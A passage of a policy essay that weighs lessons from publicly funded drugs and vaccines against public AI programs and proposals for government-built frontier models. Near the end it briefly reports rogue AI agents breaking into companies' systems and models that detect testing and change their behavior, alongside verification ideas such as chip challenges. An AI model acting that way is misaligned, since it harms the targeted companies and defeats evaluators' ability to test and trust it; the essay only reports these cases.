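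A trial can also be too short to reveal a drug's harm. NIH doctors had given fialuridine to patients for two or four weeks before they began a longer trial in 1993. After about three months, one patient's liver failed. The doctors stopped the drug for everyone, but several patients kept getting worse. The drug had damaged mitochondria, the parts of cells that produce energy, and the effects took weeks to appear.

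Standard animal tests had not revealed this danger, so the main failure lay in the drug itself. Reviewers disagreed about whether the doctors should have noticed it sooner. The FDA pointed to warning signs in earlier trials that researchers had blamed on the patients' hepatitis or on other medicines. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, found in 1995 that the researchers had acted properly given what they knew. Public funding did not cause the drug's toxicity, and the trial's small size limited the number of victims.

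Operation Warp Speed saved time by overlapping stages of development. It kept the large final trials and, as D'Souza and colleagues note, expanded them to get better data on safety and effectiveness. The phase 3 trials typically enrolled 30,000 people or more. A trial that gives the vaccine to half of 30,000 participants can reliably reveal a harm that affects one in 5,000. Early production mostly put government money at risk, and the public could not get the vaccines until the FDA had reviewed the trial results.

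Independent safety boards could also halt the trials. Their members are outside experts who can see which participants received the vaccine, while the company's staff cannot. AstraZeneca's American trial stopped for almost seven weeks in 2020 after a British volunteer developed a neurological illness. Janssen's trial paused that October after a young man had a blood clot in his brain. Experts could not establish a link to the vaccine from one case, and the trial resumed. Doctors later recognized his illness as the clotting disorder that appeared after public vaccination began.

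This disorder combines dangerous clots with a shortage of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. In Britain it affected about 16 in every million people who had a first dose of the AstraZeneca vaccine, so researchers would have needed to vaccinate nearly 190,000 people in a trial to be likely to see one case. Doctors in several European countries noticed the pattern in March 2021. In the United States, regulators paused the Janssen vaccine that April after six cases among nearly seven million recipients.

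The clotting disorder came from the vaccines' design, and there is no good evidence that a slower program with trials of the same size would have found it. Waiting longer would have given doctors more time to study the one early case, but it would also have left people unprotected during the pandemic. Once other vaccines were available, regulators could steer younger people toward them, because the young faced less danger from COVID-19 and more from clots than older people did.

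### Ixchiq after approval

Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne disease that can cause severe joint pain for months. Ixchiq, made by the French company Valneva, was the first vaccine against it. In 2019, CEPI agreed to provide about $23 million for its development, with EU support, and later added more. Ixchiq contains a live but weakened virus. Its main trial measured whether the vaccine produced an immune response. The trial had just over 4,000 participants, according to Big Molecule Watch's *UK's MHRA Grants Marketing Authorization for Chikungunya Vaccine* (2025).

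The FDA approved Valneva's chikungunya vaccine in November 2023 under its accelerated procedure, which let the company wait until after approval to confirm that the vaccine prevents disease. The label warned that the vaccine could cause chikungunya-like symptoms. In May 2025, after reports of serious illness, US officials recommended a pause for people aged 60 and over. The FDA lifted the pause on August 6 with stronger warnings, but suspended the license 16 days later. FDA (2025) attributes one death from brain inflammation directly to the vaccine, because tests found the vaccine virus in the fluid around the patient's brain and spine.

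Valneva abandoned the US market for its chikungunya vaccine in January 2026. Reuters' *Valneva withdraws application for standard US approval of its chikungunya shot* (2026) reports that the FDA had also put further trials on hold because of a new serious adverse event. On January 29, the agency revoked the vaccine's license at Valneva's request and released the company from its remaining study obligations, according to FDA's *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation* (2026).

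European regulators reached different decisions. In July 2025, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) decided to lift a temporary restriction on vaccinating people aged 65 and over, noting that they might benefit most because chikungunya is more dangerous for them (EMA's *Ixchiq*). In June 2026, its experts recommended limiting the vaccine to people at high risk of infection (EMA's *Ixchiq* (2026)). Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) first ruled out the vaccine for people aged 60 and over (MHRA's *IXCHIQ Chikungunya vaccine updates to restrictions of use following safety review* (2026)), then withdrew its authorization in October. According to MHRA's *IXCHIQ Chikungunya vaccine* (2026), the benefits for British travelers no longer outweighed the risks, and some people with no known health problems had serious reactions.

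Valneva disagrees with the decision but chose not to appeal because it had sold little of the vaccine in Britain (Valneva, 2026). The company says the review relied on safety data that were already known. The vaccine remains authorized in the EU, Canada and Brazil. More than 61,000 people have received it in a pilot program in Brazil, without any new safety problem. Worldwide, people have received about 187,000 doses.

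The right decision depends heavily on where someone lives. The 21 hospitalizations reported by August 2025 amount to about one for every 9,000 of those doses, and the true rate was probably higher because many of the doses came later. If one chikungunya infection in 50 leads to a hospital stay and the vaccine prevents every infection, vaccination would prevent more hospital stays than it caused only for people with more than about a 1 in 180 chance of infection. Someone living through an outbreak in Brazil could easily face that risk, while a tourist on a two-week trip usually would not.

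### Keeping the judge apart from the funder

When the same organization pays for a product and judges its safety, a safety problem with the product also reflects badly on the organization's own decisions. In 1955, the laboratory that licensed polio vaccine was part of the NIH, whose main job was to support medical research. Congress's reaction to the Cutter disaster led to a larger regulator, but it also stayed inside the NIH until 1972, when the FDA took over vaccine regulation.

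The FDA has never been fully separate from the government's vaccine programs, because it belongs to the same health department as the agencies that fund them. In 2020, it authorized hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 on weak evidence after President Trump praised the drug. That October, it resisted pressure and told vaccine companies it would require two months of follow-up. The White House objected because this ruled out a vaccine before the presidential election. Separate staff and published standards help, but political leaders can still pressure a regulator they control.

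Having several regulators provides another check. Ixchiq's funders could not keep the vaccine on the market in Britain or the United States, and neither country could stop patients in Brazil from getting it. Public funding can also make a regulator's job easier, because a funder that doesn't depend on sales can require grantees to publish every result. The NIH audit shows that such requirements achieve little if the funder keeps paying researchers who ignore them.

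### Who pays for injuries

Governments often promise vaccine makers that they will pay for injuries caused by the vaccines. In 1976, insurers refused to cover the swine flu vaccine, and manufacturers would not release it without protection from lawsuits. Congress passed a law that August under which injured people had to sue the federal government instead of the manufacturers. The government eventually paid about $90 million in claims, on top of the $135 million it had set aside for the campaign.

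Since the late 1980s, the United States has had a separate program to compensate people injured by routine childhood vaccines. Lawsuits had driven companies out of the market, and by the end of 1984 only one was still supplying the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A small tax on each dose funds the compensation, and claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

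COVID-19 vaccines fall under a 2005 emergency law that is much harsher on patients, who can sue a manufacturer only for willful misconduct. If contaminated doses from the Baltimore plant had reached the public, injured patients could not have sued over carelessness alone. Patients can apply to a government compensation program, normally within a year of vaccination, but it pays nothing for pain and suffering. By mid-2024 it had received more than 13,000 claims over COVID-19 products and paid fewer than 20. Britain's scheme pays a flat £120,000, but only to people assessed as at least 60% disabled.

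Governments have the strongest case for taking over manufacturers' liability in an emergency, when they want companies to supply millions of doses quickly at a modest price. A company might refuse if one rare side effect could bankrupt it. Vaccinated people also protect others, so it is fair for taxpayers to share the cost of vaccine injuries. COVAX set up a no-fault compensation scheme for its poorer members because manufacturers would not supply countries that left them open to lawsuits.

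Critics reply that companies have less reason to be careful when nobody can sue them. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal documents that regulators never saw. There is little direct evidence on how much this matters for vaccines, and manufacturers still face inspections, recalls and lost sales. Emergent lost its government contract even though no patient sued. Compensation is the weaker part of the American arrangement. The government removed patients' right to sue immediately but has been slow to provide the payments meant to replace it.

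### The limits of famous accidents

Cases that lead to official inquiries are a poor sample of publicly backed medicines. They attract attention because many people were exposed, the government was involved, or the failure was unusually dramatic. Vaccines are overrepresented, partly because healthy people take them and expect very little risk. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, count 166 drugs removed from the US market between 1955 and 2026, for safety or other reasons, and few are widely known.

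Inquiries also begin with people harmed by a product. Investigators seldom count the people who would have died if it had arrived later, or the dangerous candidates that a careful trial stopped early. Because they know the outcome, a faint warning can look obvious to them, though it may have been one of dozens that officials had to assess at the time.

Comparing withdrawal rates would avoid some of these problems, but withdrawals are too rare for a reliable comparison. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 4.2% of new drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, and it cites a US figure of 2.9%. If the rate were 3% for privately developed drugs and 6% for publicly developed ones, researchers would need about 750 drugs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only 40 of the 557 drugs in the study of a smaller NIH had patents that acknowledged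 the agency's support. Among those 40, researchers would expect about one withdrawal if public funding made no difference, and two or three if it doubled the rate.

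## Public AI programs and proposals so far

Several countries already fund AI, mostly by giving researchers time on large computers. A few programs have trained language models, and one funds safety research. None has built a frontier model, and all are too new for the kind of evaluation Gavi commissioned for its vaccine schemes.

### Computing for American researchers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American scientists access to chips, data and AI models that their universities may be unable to afford. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot connects researchers with computing from federal agencies, universities and more than 25 private partners instead of building one large machine. NSF says it has supported over 800 research projects so far.

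The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but the NSF is now making it permanent (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). The San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, to run a national portal and help people use it (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The NSF is also putting $100 million into regional computing hubs, starting with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

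Counts of users and projects show that scientists want free computing, but not what they discovered with it or how many would have found computing elsewhere.

The Genesis Mission is much larger. President Trump created it in November 2025 with an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project and put the Department of Energy in charge. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and similar help.

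By October 2026 the Genesis Mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). One team plans to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electric grid in 24 hours, and another wants to speed up the design and licensing of nuclear plants. A $293 million competition drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. The department had already announced $320 million in awards in December 2025, which went largely to national laboratories, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025). It added $159 million in October 2026, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026). These figures measure spending and interest, and it is too early to look for discoveries.

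The mission's first supercomputer, Lux, came online at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in less than a year. It entered the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers in November 2026 (ORNL's *The Genesis Mission*). A larger machine, Discovery, should follow in 2028, according to StorageReview's *AMD’s Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes two more at Argonne National Laboratory: Equinox, expected to be delivered in 2026 with 10,000 Nvidia chips, and Solstice, with 100,000.

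Solstice would be big enough to train a large general model. At 400 trillion operations per second each, its chips could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in five weeks. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). But Genesis is meant to speed up science, so many projects will have to share the machine.

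Congress has been less enthusiastic than the White House. Both chambers rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would limit Genesis work in three of the department's offices to about $467.8 million. The department is running on temporary funding that expires on December 11, 2026. Darío Gil, the mission's director, told Wilkinson that it would take a decade and was "limited by funding."

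Some of the money may also come at the expense of other science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). If AI projects displace other research, the gain to science will be smaller than the $5 billion suggests.

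### European supercomputers and the models trained on them

The European Union and its member states share a network of public supercomputers through a joint body called EuroHPC. They are adding "AI factories," centers that combine these machines with data, training and advice for researchers and companies. EuroHPC had selected 19 factories by late 2025. The planned budget for the supercomputers and AI factories together is about €10 billion from 2021 to 2027. The European Commission has also proposed a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

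The largest EU-funded model project is OpenEuroLLM, in which 20 institutions are developing open multilingual models. It has more than 10 million chip-hours on four EuroHPC machines. Tan and colleagues support public AI, and one of them receives OpenEuroLLM funding, but they call the quality of the project's models "still unremarkable" compared with open-weight families such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi.

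Ten million chip-hours, at 400 trillion operations per second, is about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Even if the consortium spent them all on a single model, that would be less computing than OpenAI used for GPT-4 more than three years ago. Earlier European projects had even less because they divided public computing among separate models for Finnish, Norwegian, Italian and other languages.

The best-known finished model is Switzerland's Apertus, which two public universities and the national supercomputing center built and released in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text), about the same size and amount of training text as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from July 2024. By the usual rule of thumb, training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a third of GPT-4's total.

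That would take about 4.4 million chip-hours at the same speed. At $2 per chip-hour, the final training run would have cost about $9 million, excluding salaries, data and earlier experiments. Belfield put the cost of a frontier training run in 2024 at $10 million to $100 million, counting only the share of the hardware's value that the run used up. Apertus was therefore cheap, but well behind the frontier. OpenAI had released GPT-5 a month earlier, and Apertus was closer in ability to the open-weight models of 2024.

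The main advantage of Apertus, the Swiss model, is that anyone can inspect its training data and methods, which companies seldom reveal even when they let people download a model. Running it also costs money. The nonprofit Public AI Inference Utility offers it to the public for free, using computing provided by donors in several countries, so access depends on their continued support.

Public computing has occasionally been enough for developers to match the leading companies. The nonprofit LAION used European public supercomputers to train models that link images or sounds with text. According to Tan and colleagues, LAION's models and others from open communities matched or beat similar models from closed laboratories at release. LAION's audio model had 14 million monthly downloads in January 2026, compared with 6 million for a popular small version of Llama. Models of this kind need far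 less computing than a frontier language model, which is probably why a nonprofit could compete.

Europe's plans for a "CERN for AI" have so far produced something much smaller than CERN. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, in a plan inspired by the physics laboratory. In November 2025 the commission launched a pilot called RAISE with €107 million, about a thousandth of that amount, to pool computing, data and talent for scientists who use AI.

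### British grants for alignment research

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, also runs the Alignment Project, a grant program for research on how to make AI systems do what people intend and remain under human control. The program opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. New partners have since brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

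The program received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. It funded 60, or about one in 13 of the original applications. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the program can also offer cloud computing and advice from the institute's researchers.

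The projects take different approaches. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is working on a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives, including what an AI system remembers, affect its behavior. A Stanford team is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

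This is push funding for early research, and there are no results to judge yet. The funders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, so companies are helping to pay for research on the dangers of their own products. Independent experts review the proposals, which gives the companies less influence than if they chose the projects themselves.

The program's future is uncertain despite the demand. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the grants, it said applications for another round would open that summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute still expects to offer other academic grants. An alignment team that needs several years of support cannot count on this program.

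### Proposals to build frontier AI

Other people want governments to do much more, mostly by paying for AI development. One proposal, a public equity fund, would only give taxpayers a share of what companies already own.

| Proposal | Main advocates | What public money would buy | Does it fund development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public option | Ezra Klein, Bruce Schneier | A model under public control | Yes |
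| Operation Warp Speed for AI | Sebastien Laye | Research projects, coordination, tests and security | Yes |
| Allied public-private partnership | Haydn Belfield | Shared data centers and frontier training runs | Yes |
| "Airbus for AI" | Joshua Tan and others | Models from a group of national public utilities | Yes |
| Public equity fund | Senator Bernie Sanders | Nothing, because companies would hand over stock | No |
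| Nationalization | Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders | OpenAI and Anthropic, if investors abandon them | Yes, after the takeover |

Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, called in May 2026 for a frontier-level model under public control. According to a summary by the chatbot Claude in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), Klein also wants cheaper computing for universities and public agencies, new public datasets, and guaranteed markets for AI products that solve public problems. He compares these guaranteed markets, a form of pull funding, to Operation Warp Speed. To support his case, he also cites the Protein Data Bank, which has had public funding since the 1970s and provided training data for AI systems that predict the shapes of proteins.

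Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, wants a public model to compete with private ones. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Schneier (2026) argues that companies would have to match or beat the public model to win customers, and gives Apertus as an example. But Apertus is far behind the frontier, so it puts little pressure on companies whose customers want the most capable models. It could still set a standard for openness. In an earlier essay, *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, Schneier argued that AI deserves a place inside government, as medical research has at the NIH.

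Lilian Coral, writing in SSIR, a journal on social innovation, takes the Human Genome Project as a model for an open public language model. Congress spent $3.8 billion on it from 1988 to 2003. Laboratories in several countries shared the work, and governments agreed to publish each DNA sequence within 24 hours. Up to 5% of the budget went to research on ethical, legal and social questions. Coral admits that AI has no endpoint like a completed map of the genome, since a public language model would need replacing repeatedly.

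In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye makes the most direct appeal to vaccine development. He proposes building an AI system that automates AI research well enough to fit ten years of progress into one. The government would define the goal and the tests for it, fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and startups, coordinate computing, and protect the work from foreign spies. Laye prefers this to a Manhattan Project because most leading researchers already work for a handful of companies. He cites a workshop where forecasters and policy experts were also skeptical that the government could manage such a project directly.

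Laye was certain that the right coordination would achieve the goal within a year. He offered no estimate of the cost and no evidence that poor coordination was holding the companies back.

Benson Pham, a student writing in the Alexander Hamilton Society's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, proposes a consortium of companies that would speed up permits and power connections for data centers. It would also fund research that no single company has enough reason to pay for, such as safety tests, but would not build AI products. Pham models it on SEMATECH, which had a $200 million annual budget. The Defense Department paid half, and 14 American chipmakers together paid the other half. Pham credits SEMATECH with reviving the US chip industry but does not examine what would have happened without it.

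Belfield's plan, the most expensive, would have the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies train frontier models together in shared data centers. Belfield expected that by 2030 a data center for the largest training run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could risk. Sharing the cost would reduce the amount each government puts at risk. Allies also control parts of the supply chain that the United States needs, including Dutch chipmaking equipment and Taiwanese factories.

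Belfield considers CERN a poor model for an allied AI project because particle physics has little military use and members need not fear that others will steal the results. He prefers the F-35 fighter jet, whose partner countries got access and contracts according to how much they paid, though he acknowledges that it became notorious for delays and cost overruns. He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgments. The low feasibility ranking matters most, since the other advantages depend on governments agreeing to the project.

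An "Airbus for AI" would be less centralized. Airbus began as a joint venture between European countries that wanted to compete with American aircraft makers. Tan and colleagues describe an AI version as a partnership of many national bodies, each organized as a public utility. Members could pool the computing power they now divide among small national models.

### Equity, taxes and nationalization

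Senator Bernie Sanders wants AI companies to pay a one-time 50% tax in stock, which would go into a public fund. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Debatable* that President Trump has shown interest in a similar idea, after taking government stakes in other companies with links to national security. Under either version, the public would share in the companies' gains. But a tax paid in stock would not give companies new money for research or provide the public with an AI system to use.

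Several senators objected to government ownership. Angus King pointed out that a government with shares in a company might hesitate to pass regulations that would lower the company's profits. Tim Kaine worried that other companies would expect to lose government contracts to the one the government partly owned. Mike Rounds feared that the government would end up with a stake in the wrong company. A fund that held shares in the whole industry would address Rounds's concern and ease Kaine's, but it would give the government a financial interest in lighter regulation of every AI company.

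Schneier would pursue the two goals separately, using taxes, such as a levy on data centers' energy use, to share the profits and a separate public model to change how AI develops. This avoids the conflicts that come with owning shares, but the public model would need its own budget.

In August 2026, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They would turn the companies' research divisions into something like national laboratories and run their data centers as regulated utilities. They argue that frontier models may never make lasting profits because each one loses its value within months and competitors give similar models away.

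If frontier models lose money because they quickly become outdated, taxpayers would have to pay to replace the government's models too. Schneier and Sanders reply that a public laboratory could save money by avoiding rival training runs that mainly impress investors, and by spending only as much on each model as the public benefit justifies. That would work better if private companies and other countries slowed down too.

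### Objections to government-built AI

Critics say that government is too slow. *The government has no business in AI*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, cites the failed launch of Healthcare.gov and predicts that a public model would be "obsolete before it was finished." Tan and colleagues answer that public institutions also produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope, though Hubble launched years late with a flawed mirror. The quick installation of Lux is better evidence that a government can move fast, at least when it buys commercial chips. Training a competitive model every few months is much harder, and no public program has done it.

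Recruiting and keeping skilled staff may be a more serious obstacle than money. In Lockwood (2024), *A critique of the call for public AI*, a supercomputing specialist calls the workforce the biggest hurdle and says advocates wrongly assume that higher pay would solve it. Schneier and Sanders would cut salaries at the nationalized companies to civil service levels and let unhappy employees leave. If private laboratories were still hiring, many of the people who made the companies worth taking over might leave for them.

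The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can attract some of these people. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It attributes this to an unusual structure that lets it work like a startup. But it tests models and funds research, which takes fewer people and much less computing power than building a frontier model.

CEI also expects politics to distort decisions. Legislators might fight over where to put data centers, or require union labor and American equipment. Pham would use some of these pressures to protect a program from sudden cuts, by spreading the work among utilities, defense contractors and universities in many states. That would also make wasteful spending harder to stop. As safeguards, Pham proposes independent audits, competitive contracts, payments tied to milestones, and a vote in Congress every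 five years on whether to continue.

The last common objection is that building public models would be wasteful, because companies already offer advanced models cheaply or for free and governments would have to compete with them for scarce chips and engineers. Tan and colleagues respond that governments already spend money on AI and could benefit the public more by spending it differently. They also warn that companies can withdraw what they now give away. Alibaba ended free access to its Qwen Code programming tool in April 2026, and Meta has reportedly stopped releasing open-weight Llama models.

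That is a good reason for governments to secure reliable access to AI, but a weaker reason to train a frontier model. If the license allows continued use, nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a public body has already downloaded. The public body could adapt and run that model for much less than training a new one, though the model would start to fall behind if companies stopped releasing better versions.

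## How far the drug evidence applies to building AI models

Laye calls a program an "Operation Warp Speed for AI", which assumes that AI development has the features that made the vaccine program worth its cost. D'Souza and colleagues applied their five conditions for a program like Warp Speed to Alzheimer's disease and carbon removal, but not to AI. The three products that a public AI program might make each meet a different set of these conditions.

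| Condition | Public frontier model | Adapted model for public services or research | Safety and verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| National importance | Met | Rarely met | Met |
| Time pressure | Disputed | Rarely met | Probably met |
| Unusual coordination | Met | Not met | Met for tools that need access to companies or other countries |
| Well-defined technical goal | Not met | Met | Met for some tools |
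| Inadequate commercial market | Mostly not met | Met for poor or small groups of users | Met for tools that check on companies |

### A public frontier model

American politicians already treat frontier AI as a national priority. In 2024 a US commission on relations with China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). AGI means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people.

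The work would also take unusual coordination. Belfield projected in 2024 that the largest training run of 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. No single agency controls the power lines, building permits, chip supplies and protection from spies that such a project requires.

The goal is much harder to define for AI models than for drugs. Warp Speed had to deliver 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine, but nobody can write a similar specification for a frontier model. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition of "frontier AI" and describes the frontier as a moving boundary. A government could promise to match the best model now on sale, but companies would have better ones by the time it finished. The Institute for Progress makes a related point about products such as smartphones.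 It doubts that Warp Speed's methods would speed up their development, because nobody knows in advance what buyers will want.

The market condition also fails, because companies are spending heavily on AI without a public program. They are doing so even though the industry had no clear path to profit yet in 2024, according to Lockwood, the supercomputing specialist. Anthropic, a leading AI company, reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing covered by Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The official budget for all of Warp Speed was $18 billion.

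AI companies don't need a public program to make them hurry, because a company that falls months behind can lose its customers, unlike a vaccine maker with a guaranteed order.

A public frontier model therefore does not qualify for an emergency program. The best argument for building one anyway is that revenue measures only what customers will pay for, which may differ from what serves the public. A position paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator argues that the government needs its own frontier models for safety research, and that publicly accountable staff should be the first to encounter any dangerous abilities that emerge. Lockwood replies that the government could not compete with the largest AI companies and should work with them instead.

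The Vanderbilt paper makes a good case for letting public researchers examine frontier models closely. Access to companies' models would allow this at far lower cost than building a public model, so the case for building one is strong only if companies refuse access or limit it too much. Even then, the case would be for a permanent laboratory, because an emergency program would probably disband after replacing its model once or twice at most.

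### An adapted model for public services or research

A model that helps a tax office answer letters in Finnish is useful, but waiting another year for it does little harm. One agency can manage the project, and officials can easily define the goal before work begins by specifying the tasks, the acceptable error rate and the cost of each answer. Companies already sell many services of this kind, so the market falls short mainly for users who have little money or use a language with few speakers.

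D'Souza and colleagues distinguish innovation missions, which create a new technology, from infrastructure missions, which spread an existing one. Building adapted models is closer to the second kind. One American infrastructure mission was the effort to stop computers failing at the start of the year 2000, which cost $183 billion in 2023 dollars. Most adapted models don't need anything so ambitious, and a modest, steady budget suits them better because each project can use lessons from the one before.

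That could change quickly if many public services came to rely on the same few models and then lost access to them, perhaps through a security flaw or a political dispute. Replacing them across hundreds of agencies would be urgent and need central direction. But governments can prepare by keeping a tested open-weight model in reserve, which would be cheaper than improvising a replacement.

### Safety and verification tools

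The harm from a missing safety tool could be very large and fall mostly on people outside the company that built the model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finalized a framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents broke into companies' systems. Delay matters because a test for a dangerous ability is much less useful once someone has used that ability.

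Companies will buy tools that make their products more reliable, but they have little reason to buy tools that let outsiders catch them breaking an agreement. Testing these tools also takes coordination, because testers may need unreleased models, classified information or permission to enter data centers abroad.

Whether the goal is well defined depends on the tool. Belfield describes a proposal for finding secret training runs, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with undeclared work, but the auditor learns nothing else about what it is doing. Suppose 1% of a data center's chips are working on a secret run and would all fail the challenge. An auditor who tests 300 chips has a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A funder could write a specification for this tool, with a detection rate, a limit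 on false alarms and a cost per chip. A tool that met the specification would still miss any data center the auditor didn't know about.

A tool that reveals a model's real aims is much further off. Developers often train models by rewarding the behavior they want. Rendall and colleagues explain that developers can then see what a model does but largely don't know why, because many different goals can lead to the same behavior. An emergency program to solve this problem might fail for lack of basic science, as the wartime work on anthrax did.

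Verification tools that use known engineering are thus the best candidates for an emergency program, while long-term grants better suit research into models' aims. In either case, the funder should support some unfashionable ideas. D'Souza and colleagues cite an economic model in which researchers crowd into the most promising approaches and neglect the others.

A crash program may not help even with verification tools. Warp Speed saved time by paying for large trials and factories early, but safety tools are mostly software and mainly need skilled people and access to models. Getting the tools used is also a problem, because a vaccine protects the person who takes it, while a chip-checking tool achieves nothing until a law or treaty makes data center owners accept it.

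### Differences between drugs and AI models

The conditions help a government decide when to hurry. Most of the drug evidence comes from slower programs, and how well it applies to AI depends on what made those programs work.

DNDi could develop drugs with a small staff because companies lent it compounds and expertise, and because much of the underlying science was public. The AI Now Institute, a research organization that wants stronger regulation of AI, notes that the FDA makes drug companies submit large amounts of internal documentation and releases some of it to the public. Leading AI companies have reasons to keep such information to themselves. A public AI team can draw on published research and on open-source software that companies, universities and governments have built together, but it can't look up how a leading company trained its newest model.

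Entering the field at the frontier also costs far more than developing a new drug. GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computing to train as GPT-2, and Belfield thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. He expected the largest training runs to need a data center costing at least $200 billion, which would pay for almost 390 new drugs at $516 million each. The clearest lesson from the vaccine models is to back several candidates that may fail for different reasons, but a government that can afford only one frontier project can't do that.

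It may need that advice less, though. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, while AI models have so far improved fairly reliably as developers used more computing and data. The greater danger is paying for a model that works but is already out of date.

If a drug costs $500 million to develop and stays useful for 20 years, it costs $25 million a year. A model that costs the same to develop but needs replacing every year costs 20 times as much per year. Funders of drug research can also pause without losing the medicines they have already paid for.

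AI models are much easier to copy than vaccines. Once a public body releases a model's parameters, every country can download them on the same day, so nobody has to wait for a first copy. Chips to run the model would be scarce instead. But easy copying also makes mistakes harder to correct. Officials could recall Cutter's polio vaccine in 1955, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Models that developers want to keep private are also targets for thieves. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached even the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. That level would probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees.

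The last difference is in how people measure success. The AI Now Institute says drug regulators have a comparatively simple task, which is to judge whether a drug works by an endpoint agreed in advance. Developers of general AI models seldom make claims specific enough to test, and a system that performs well in controlled conditions may fail in ordinary use. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and change their behavior, as Rendall and colleagues note, whereas a virus does not act differently in a drug trial.

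Most of these differences are smaller for an adapted model with a single job. It costs less, needs less secret knowledge, and can be evaluated with a test designed for that job. The evidence on DNDi and other small developers is therefore more useful for adapted models than for frontier ones.

### Repurposing a drug and adapting a model

DNDi's new combinations and new uses of existing drugs cost less than a fifth as much as its estimate for an entirely new compound. Reusing an existing drug or adapting an open-weight model saves money because someone else has already paid for the most expensive stage. Apertus, the Swiss model, was trained on 15 trillion fragments of text. If computing for the original run is priced at $9 million, training the model further on 15 billion fragments of medical text would take about a thousandth as much, or roughly $9,000 worth. Preparing the data, testing the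 model and running it would cost much more.

The parallel is weaker on safety. A repurposed drug is still the same molecule, so doctors' experience of its side effects remains relevant. Further training changes an AI model and can weaken safeguards the original developer built in. A public body that retrains a model therefore has to repeat many of the safety tests, often without knowing what data the developer used.

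The FDA has a partial answer for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can agree with the agency in advance on which changes it may make without a new review. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) singles out this arrangement as an important innovation. A public agency could do something similar for an adapted model, for example by allowing new vocabulary without a full review but requiring one for new kinds of medical advice.

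Both approaches also depend on what companies choose to share. Companies lose little by letting DNDi search for drugs against diseases where they expect few sales. But an open-weight model can compete with its maker's own paid service, which gives the company a reason to stop releasing new versions. DNDi also agrees on access with its partners in advance, while a government that downloads a free model usually has no agreement about later models.

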